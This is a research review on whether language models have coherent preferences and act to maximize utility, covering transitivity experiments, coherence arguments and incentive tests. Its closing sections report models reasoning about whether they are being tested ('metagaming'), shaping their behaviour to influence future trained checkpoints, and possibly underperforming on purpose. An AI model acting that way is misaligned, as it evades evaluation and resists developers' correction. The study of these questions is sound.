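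Fewer sets fit a mixture of rankings than fit a single ranking because the mixture standard also restricts how strong the preferences are. Suppose a model always chooses A over B and B over C, but chooses A over C only half the time. This meets the weak standard for the ranking A, B, C. It doesn't fit a mixture, because every ranking in the mixture would have to put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C. Chawla and colleagues found more support for mixtures in their study of latent orderings, but they compared how well different models predicted choices and didn't require an exact match.

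The order of presentation had a large effect. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, reversing the order changed the ranking or the choices that violated it. In one block, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst with the pairs in one order and as the second least bad with the order reversed.

Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choice probabilities over all 12 sets. Four of the five models now met both the weak standard and the mixture standard, with nearly the same ranking. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 separate sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averaged choices didn't match the ranking from any single set.

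A simple example shows how averaging can do this. Suppose a model slightly prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.55, and that listing an option first raises its probability by 0.4 while listing it second lowers it by 0.4.

| Option shown first in each pair | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.15 | A over B, B over C, C over A |
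| B, C and A | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.95 | B over A, A over C, C over B |
| Average of the two | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | A over B, B over C, A over C |

Presenting the options in the two orders produces cycles in opposite directions, but the average of the results fits a ranking. This average correctly recovers the model's slight preference. In use, however, the model sees the options in only one order, and its choices depend mostly on that order.

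Position effects can create an apparent ranking as well as hide a real one. If every pair lists the principles in the same order, a model that always picks the first option will appear to rank them in that order, and reversing the pairs will reverse the ranking. A set that meets the weak standard may therefore not be evidence that a model weighs moral principles.

Averaging can also make a consistent model look inconsistent. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which the probabilities of x over y, y over z and x over z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a ranking, but the averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle. This can't happen with the mixture standard, because if two sets each fit a mixture of rankings, their average fits a combination of the two mixtures.

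Some differences between the 12 sets may be reasonable, because each block contains different acts. A model might rate trapping cats as worse than insulting one's country, but hitting a student's hand with a ruler as less bad than some other insult. Differences caused only by reversing the order are harder to defend.

### Choices between gambles

These rankings of outcomes don't amount to expected-utility functions unless the model also treats gambles consistently. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles from earlier experiments with people. In one set, the gambles run in small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Someone might ignore the small differences in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize each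 time, but choose the better odds when comparing the two ends, which would make their preferences cyclic.

Song and colleagues ran 600 statistical comparisons between a transitive model and one with no such restriction. Only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and 10 of those were against the model that assumes a mixture of rankings rather than the one that assumes a single weak ranking. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, which were trained further after the base versions learned to predict text. This doesn't necessarily show that post-training makes models less coherent, because the researchers pooled responses across both orders of presenting the gambles. A base model that chose at random or by position would have pooled probabilities near one half, so it could fit both transitive models without having any preferences about the gambles.

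*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested twelve models, with reasoning off, on choices between investment portfolios with different expected returns and risks. It corrected for position by comparing the two orders, and transitivity scores then ranged from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for four of the models. Before the correction, position strongly affected choices between identical portfolios, with nine of the twelve models choosing almost entirely by label.

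The same experiment found much lower scores for "independence", ranging from 0.122 to 0.920. Here the term means the independence of irrelevant alternatives, not the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom. It requires the odds of choosing A over B to stay the same when a third option is added. The researchers added a portfolio that was worse than both A and B in return and risk. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest average score, which corresponds to a roughly 15-fold change in the odds between A and B. Such a change can leave the order of A and B intact, but a utility fitted to pairs may then poorly predict how strongly a model favours one option out of three.

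Tak and colleagues tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Across several model families and sizes, models complied more often when they could reason before answering. The team concluded that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched sharply from choosing a sure payment to choosing a gamble at about the point where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the payment.

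That behaviour fits expected-utility theory, but it may reflect skill at arithmetic more than the model's own values. A model that computes average winnings and picks the larger number will automatically satisfy the independence axiom. Amounts of money are already numbers, whereas a model comparing a parrot with a legal reform would have to assign the numbers itself.

The preferences also depended on the prompt. When Tak and colleagues told the model to act as if it felt mild fear, it refused every gamble. Yet emotional prompts lowered its overall compliance with the axioms only modestly. A model can therefore be fairly coherent under each prompt but have very different preferences from one prompt to another. An agent with a single utility function would have the same preferences under every prompt, unless the prompt changed the outcomes or their probabilities.

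Random noise in a model's choices can also produce violations of independence that look systematic. Suppose a model chooses a sure payment A over a gamble B 90 percent of the time. Dividing the chance of winning in both options by five gives gambles C and D. Independence requires an agent that prefers A to B to prefer C to D as well, but the difference in expected utility between C and D is only a fifth as large. If the noise is the same in both choices, as in Bradley–Terry, the model chooses C over D only 61 percent of the time. It therefore chooses A and then D, an apparent violation, in 35 percent of trials, but B and then C, the opposite violation, in only 6 percent, even though it follows expected utility apart from the noise.

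*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) discusses this problem in experiments on people. Researchers testing language models face it too whenever they sample answers at random. One way to reduce it is to ask how much each gamble is worth instead of asking for a choice between two.

However, language models can give inconsistent answers even when asked for amounts. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility in dollars could reproduce the numerical judgments that models make from a person's description of what they want. As the title indicates, the judgments are not consistent with each other. They concern the person's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about the model's own.

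*Revealed Rationality* cites work showing that people can exploit language models' inconsistent answers with money pumps and with combinations of bets that guarantee the model a loss. It also notes that a model could satisfy every axiom and still pursue goals its developers don't want.

### Why the results differ

The headline figures are closer than they look, because the studies count failures differently. Mazeika and colleagues report the chance of a cycle in a single trio, while Wasson and colleagues count a whole set as a failure if its seven principles contain any cycle. Seven principles make 35 trios. If 1.4 percent of trios formed cycles independently, about 61 percent of sets would contain none, close to the 60 percent that fitted a ranking. But cycles overlap, because one unusual choice can create several, so the share of trios with cycles is probably somewhat higher than 1.4 percent.

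Measured consistency also depends on which options are compared. The chooser with five levels would look consistent on random trios from a list of 500 outcomes, but it would almost never produce a complete ranking of seven options from the same level. Wasson and colleagues chose acts of similar severity, and many ladder steps are small compared with the differences between unrelated outcomes. The order in which options are presented matters most in close comparisons like these, and only Wasson and colleagues tested transitivity separately for each order instead of combining the two.

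All of the results are compatible with models that reliably prefer very good outcomes to very bad ones, but whose choices between similar options change with the options' position, the other options available or the wording of the prompt. A utility function can still predict most of these models' choices. Maximizing expected utility also requires consistent preferences between similar outcomes, because a small difference in value can decide a choice between gambles.

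The tests with reasoning off may understate how consistent models are in normal use, since reasoning improved consistency in many comparisons, though not all. The studies also don't cover the newest models, as the most recent ones tested date from the first half of 2026.

### What the results show about training

These experiments compare finished models that differ in many ways. A larger model may also have been trained on more and better data and gone through different post-training. Developers seldom publish enough detail to tell whether they used a coherence filter, so we can't infer a filter's effect from a high score.

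The two comparisons between base and post-trained models gave opposite results. GLM-4.5 seemed far more coherent after post-training, while the only clear violations among the Llama models came from post-trained versions. Differences in scoring could explain the first result, and random or position-based choices by base models could explain the second. Even a comparison without these problems would measure the effect of post-training as a whole, which includes imitation of written examples and often several kinds of reward.

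Some evidence suggests that consistency comes from sources other than coherence filtering. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of more capable models resemble each other more closely, even across model families. They suggest that this is because the models were pretrained on overlapping text. Llama 2 and Llama 3 rarely violated transitivity on gambles, though both came out before *Taming the Judge* introduced its filter. The gains from reasoning came from how the models made each choice, not from additional training, since their weights stayed the same.

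## Fitting a utility function and acting to maximize one

Utility functions predict most of what current models choose when researchers ask them to compare two outcomes. The last step of the inference needs more than that, because a system can make predictable choices without working toward anything. "The model maximizes a utility function" can mean at least three things:

1. Some utility function fits everything the model has done.
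2. A simple utility function over outcomes, fitted to part of the model's behaviour, predicts what it will do in new situations.
3. The model represents possible outcomes and chooses actions because it expects them to bring about the ones it prefers.

A utility function can predict a system's behavior even if the system doesn't act to maximize it. For example, if we assume that a thermostat prefers a room at 20 degrees, we can predict that it will turn the heating on at 17 degrees and off at 22, even on days we have never observed. But if someone leaves a window open, the thermostat runs the heating all night, whereas a person who wanted a warm room would look for the cause and close the window.

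The worry about utility maximizers is mostly about systems that pursue outcomes. A system has a reason to acquire money or avoid shutdown only if it chooses actions for their later effects.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Some utility function fits any system, because an observer can always define one that rewards following whatever rule the system follows. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, applies this to complete histories with a utility function U(h, a) that is 1 if the agent would take action a after the history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent perfectly maximizes U however it behaves. Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. It maximizes the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, yet nobody would say that it has a goal. No one can money-pump it either, because it has no apparent preferences to exploit.

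An observer can describe any behavior as maximizing some utility function without violating the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because the axioms restrict how preferences relate to one another but not what they are about. If the options are complete histories and chance plays no part, the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking, and the observer can always rank the history that actually happened first.

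Such a function is useless for prediction. Suppose an agent makes twenty yes-or-no decisions, and its history consists only of its earlier answers. It could face a decision after any of 1,048,575 possible histories, and U needs an entry for each. Watching the agent once fills in only twenty of them. The other entries could be anything, so we can't use U to predict what the agent would have done if its first answer had been different.

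A function of this kind exists for every language model, before and after training, so a coherence filter can't make one more likely to exist. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) contains a natural reply, which is that if treating an agent as a utility maximizer is a good way to model it, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the model. That seems right, but whether a utility function is useful for predicting a given system is an empirical question that the theorem can't answer.

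Shah argues that intelligence doesn't guarantee goals either. An agent could predict the future very accurately without its predictions affecting its actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but this follows from what people want to build rather than from a theorem about rational choice. A milder version of this gap may exist in current AI agents. *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes whether a model can explain what an action would cause from whether that knowledge constrains it when it acts. Recent incidents give some evidence that a model can disregard what it knows, particularly after a long effort to get past an obstacle.

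Shah makes an exception for agents that contain an explicit utility function and maximize it. An explicitly represented function has to be fairly simple, and simple utility functions are likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. The filter experiments don't deliberately build such an agent. Their scores are part of the training program, and the finished model doesn't use them.

### Pressure on agents that already have goals

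Grace accepts that an observer can describe any behaviour as coherent, but denies that this makes coherence irrelevant. First, a pressure can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling out the rest. Second, whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour.

Grace illustrates this with two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy spending time there, while the other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Neither car is moving, but the couple in conflict has a reason to resolve it and will probably drive off eventually. Similarly, if the twitching robot twitches because its urges conflict, and it can notice and change this, it has a reason to stop, even though someone could write down a utility function for twitching.

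Grace also expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed on average. Suppose an agent values a red ball at somewhere between ten and fifteen blue balls, depending on the occasion. If it resolves the inconsistency, it will probably settle on a number such as twelve. It is much less likely to end up wanting a particular sequence of red and blue balls for its own sake. With a settled exchange rate, it also wastes less effort undoing its own progress, so it gets more of what it wants.

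Grace notes that this argument may not apply to a system that tends to behave in certain ways but has nothing like preferences behind that behavior. Shah's claim that we can't infer goals from intelligence alone is compatible with Grace's view that an agent with weak goals has some reason to make them more consistent. The open question for language models is then whether they have such goals, and a judge's filtered ranking of texts doesn't give them any.

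Of the routes to coherence that Grace describes, pressure from an agent's makers is the closest to a coherence filter. Suppose an assistant consistently values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days. These values don't conflict, so the assistant has no reason to change them. But if its owner would never pay $13 for a red ball, the owner has a reason to correct it. A developer could do this by training the assistant on purchases. Filtering a judge's verdicts about chatbot responses would correct it only if those verdicts covered what it buys.

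### When are two outcomes the same?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that coherent behaviour is a well-defined idea for real agents. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Ngo considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller's preferences are about complete histories, this could simply be a trip they enjoyed. We can call it a mistake only if we assume that the preferences are about states of the world at a single moment, in which case the traveller has spent $150 and gained nothing.

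On that assumption, an agent is coherent if its choices fit some fixed value u(s) for each state s, with

$$V(s) = u(s) + \max_a \mathbb{E}\,[V(s') \mid s, a],$$

where s′ is the state that follows. V(s) is the value of being in s, including everything the agent can expect afterwards if it acts as well as possible.

Ngo finds several problems with this definition. No theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, though Ngo expects a very capable agent would protect its own. The definition also excludes reasonable goals. For example, an author might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, but the state of the world in any one year may not contain enough information to tell whether the author succeeded.

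The most basic problem is that nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. The traveller arrives back in San Francisco slightly older and with memories of the trip. Strictly speaking, the traveller has not gone in a circle, and no series of choices could show that someone has. People ignore such differences when they judge each other's consistency, but no theorem requires an agent to. Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgment. Ngo has since lost confidence in the usefulness of the two definitions but stands by the broad argument.

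These problems make it impossible to prove from behaviour alone that an agent is incoherent, but they are less serious if we only want to predict what it does. We can treat the two visits to San Francisco as the same outcome and see whether our predictions come true. In their study of language models, Mazeika and colleagues similarly treated each outcome on their list as the same whether it came first or second in the question. When a model's choice changes with the order, this description leaves out something that affects the choice, and a utility function over the listed outcomes will predict the model's behaviour less well.

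### Values that depend on context

Shah, Grace and Ngo disagree about what coherence implies. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), by the pseudonymous DragonGod, questions whether intelligent systems tend toward coherence. DragonGod calls a system strongly coherent if we can describe it well as choosing actions that maximize the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states. Humans and other animals don't fit that description, and DragonGod doubts that deep learning will produce systems that do.

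The alternative comes from shard theory, which Alexander Turner and Quintin Pope developed. It treats values as context-dependent influences on decisions. A reward strengthens whichever influences are active when the model receives it. A model whose values formed this way might care about accuracy when it answers medical questions and about pleasing the user when it writes poems, without any set rate at which it would trade one for the other.

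DragonGod's main evidence is from evolution. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, and fear, play and friendship helped them do so. But mammals seem to value these things for their own sake, not as means to having descendants. Even strong selection for one objective produced many separate values. The comparison is suggestive, but developers have much more control over training than anyone had over evolution. DragonGod also describes the whole post as low-confidence speculation.

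One commenter thought that both sides could be partly right. An agent's values may gradually stop interfering with each other, especially where it cares a lot about the result. This could happen without the agent adopting a single overall utility function, because adopting one would mean changing itself in ways that its current values oppose. A second commenter objected that such an agent might still build a utility maximizer, even if it never became one. DragonGod replied that nobody knows how to design a capable maximizer directly, and that the search processes that produce capable systems don't produce maximizers. The second commenter answered that developers could put a capable mind inside a loop that generates plans and selects the one that best serves a fixed goal. If this is right, strong coherence could come from how people assemble a system, even when the model inside it has context-dependent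 values.

These views predict different experimental results. If a model has one utility function and acts on it, the preferences it reveals in a questionnaire should also show up when it writes, gives advice or carries out a task. If its values depend on context, those preferences may not show up in other settings.

### Do models work harder for prizes they prefer?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested this by fitting utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They used the same kind of utility model as Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes were government policies and lives saved across different religions, countries and animal species. Average accuracy was 94.4 percent, as mentioned earlier, and the utilities predicted at least 88.9 percent of held-out choices for every combination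 of model and type of outcome. A utility function therefore described these models well, in the sense that it predicted new choices of the same kind.

The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison used two prompts that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three judge models, which didn't see the promised outcomes, compared the two pieces in both orders, and the majority decided which was better.

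Over 8,400 pairs, writing for the preferred prize won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6 percent. Zhou and Ackerman also looked at the 28 combinations of model and task separately. None showed a clear advantage for the preferred prize after they corrected for the number of tests. They used the same procedure to compare other changes to the prompt:

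| Prompt | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred prize | Dispreferred prize | 51.2% |
| Preferred prize | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Hospital prize and an instruction to try hard | Hospital prize only | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Prize that funds something harmful | No named prize | 40.5% |

The instruction to try hard made a clear difference in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could produce better work and the judges could detect it. Part of that difference was due to length, because the judges tended to favour longer reports and the instruction made reports on technical failures, for example, about 66 words longer.

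At first sight, the 51.2 percent figure seems to show that the models don't maximize the fitted utilities, but that doesn't follow from this comparison alone. Suppose that effort e gives a model a chance p(e) of winning and has a cost c(e), and that winning is better than not winning by ΔU. A utility maximizer would choose e to maximize

$$p(e)\,\Delta U - c(e).$$

If effort has no downside for the model, it should do its best for any prize that is better than no prize. Many of the less preferred prizes still saved lives, so a utility maximizer might have worked as hard for them as for the preferred ones.

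The other comparisons deal with most of this objection. When the prize was funding for a children's hospital, an instruction to try hard still improved the writing, so the models had not been doing their best. A preferred prize produced no improvement over the same prompt. Zhou and Ackerman also compared prizes with a competition that had no stated prize, and found that the win rate didn't rise with the prize's utility. Even a prize of saving 1,000 people didn't lead to better writing than no prize. A maximizer that valued those lives and believed the offer would have put in the extra effort, unless the disutility of the effort outweighed them.

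### What the null result leaves open

The models may not have believed the offer. They had no evidence that a sponsor existed, and a model that recognizes the competition is invented has no reason to write better for its prize. The success of the effort instruction doesn't rule this out, because a model can follow an instruction to try hard whether or not it thinks the prize is real. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the essay task with reasoning turned on and again found no effect, so the models probably didn't just lack time to think about the prize. But more thinking wouldn't necessarily make the offer more believable.

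A model could also have a preference and a separate habit of giving every client the same quality of work. A human translator may care more about one charity than another but translate equally well for both. Training rewards models for good responses to all sorts of requests, so it could plausibly produce this habit. The preference would then have little influence on this kind of behaviour.

For the harmful prizes, Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that models had probably learned to avoid in training, and removed outright refusals before comparing the results. The remaining entries were worse than those written for no named prize, especially the grant summaries, which won only 29.9 percent of comparisons. The models may have written badly on purpose so that the harmful cause would lose, or the mention of something harmful may have triggered a low-effort response that training had made habitual.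 Only writing badly on purpose would mean choosing an action for its effect on the outcome, but the results are consistent with both explanations.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences from standard questionnaires don't work as incentives for these models, so apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. Their evidence supports this well for writing quality. They acknowledge that preferences might still guide models in other settings, and that they didn't test the newest frontier models.

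Evidence from other kinds of behaviour is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman discuss *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), in which models gave donation advice and refused requests in line with their preferences, but the preferences had mixed or no effect on task performance. The donation result is perhaps unsurprising, because recommending a charity is similar to choosing between two outcomes in a questionnaire. Refusing a request is less similar, so the refusals are stronger evidence that the preferences carry over, although training also teaches models directly what to refuse.

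A result in *Value Leakage* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the null. When models worked as agents on a task that led to a donation, how long they persisted depended on who would receive the money. Persistence is a form of effort, so the beneficiary does seem to affect effort in at least some settings. The results may differ because an agent repeatedly chooses whether to continue, whereas a model writing an essay has no obvious moment at which to decide how good it should be.

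Games offer another test, since players' actions directly determine payoffs. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences using only models' answers to elicitation questions. It then used them to predict the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the inequality between the two, and effects on the environment. The predictions were for the final round of several games, where players have no later moves to plan for. They differed from the actual results most consistently for the model's own payoff. For the partner's payoff and the environment, the differences varied by game and by model. So preferences fitted in one setting can mispredict choices in another, even when the actions are simple and the payoffs are explicit.

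### Do errors become more systematic in longer tasks?

If a capable model pursues a goal other than the one it was given, its failures should have a pattern, because they should all tend to serve that goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for such a pattern by running models on the same task many times and splitting their error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

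Bias is how far the model's average result is from the target, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. One that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. It doesn't measure preference cycles, so a model could score high on it and still rank outcomes transitively.

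They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software problems, and safety questions. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions. This could be because harder tasks take longer, so for science questions and software problems they also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as successful as the shorter ones, but more of their error came from variance. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about being disconnected. A model with a settled aim of avoiding shutdown would presumably be more consistent.

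As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more systematic, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

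Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like a model consistently pursuing a wrong goal. They argue that very few of the ways a complex system can behave amount to optimizing a fixed objective, so we shouldn't expect a model to do so without considerable effort. But developers do put considerable effort into training models to complete long tasks, and today's agents complete much longer ones than the 2025 models in this study.

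Error-incoherence is also limited as evidence about goals. It measures variance's share of total error, so it can rise while a model becomes more effective. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance falls from 2 to 1, total error drops from 10 to 2, but variance's share rises from 20 to 50 percent. A model can also have a goal and still vary in what it does. An archer who aims at the same target every time still misses in different directions, and an agent indifferent between several ways of reaching its goal will vary between them.

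Another limitation is that most of the tasks had a correct answer that matched what training had rewarded. The researchers split bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would become the main source of error when developers train on a poorly specified reward, because the other sources shrink as models improve. A judge that favours long answers provides such a reward, and a coherence filter does not remove that bias. The resulting model could fail very consistently by writing too much, though that is very different from planning to gain influence.

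When Hägele and colleagues averaged E answers from o4-mini, variance also fell, in proportion to 1/E, and bias stayed the same. Agents acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again, so they can't use this method, but systems that check their own plans before acting might get some of the benefit. That would make their behaviour more consistent without changing their preferences.

### Reasoning about future models

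*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* also presents evidence that models sometimes adjust their current behaviour based on how it will affect future checkpoints, the versions of a model that later training produces. They sometimes describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves. A model could act this way to protect goals it believes its developers want, but the same behaviour could also preserve bad goals.

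This is closer to pursuing outcomes than anything in the questionnaires. When a model does this, a future outcome influences its present action. An agent that wanted to keep its goals would do the same, and people expect a utility maximizer to resist having its goals changed.

This still falls well short of evidence of a utility function. A model can work toward one outcome in one context without having consistent trade-offs between that outcome and everything else. Models do this only sometimes, whereas a maximizer that cared about future models would consider them whenever its actions could affect them. A model might also just be following a learned idea of how an AI in training behaves. Even rare behaviour can matter, because training involves many episodes. If it affected one in a thousand, a million episodes would contain a thousand cases.

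A model also doesn't need a consistent set of preferences to start reasoning about its own training. Researchers at OpenAI describe "metagaming", in which a model reasons about whether it is in a test and what the test rewards. By the end of reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, this reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that the researchers struggled to tell whether the model believed it was in training. Models could also be wrong about the reward. In one kind of case, a model correctly recognized an alignment test but concluded that it should follow every instruction, when it was meant to refuse dangerous ones. Training that rewards success on difficult tasks gives a model a reason to work out what counts as success, whether or not anyone has removed contradictions from the reward.

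A stronger test of pursuit would vary only whether the model believes its actions can affect its successors. In some episodes, researchers could tell it that developers will discard the results and train no future model on them. If the model tries to shape its successors only when it believes it can, it is probably choosing those actions for their consequences. If it behaves the same way in both cases, the reasoning is more likely a habit of speech or a rule it follows regardless of the outcome.
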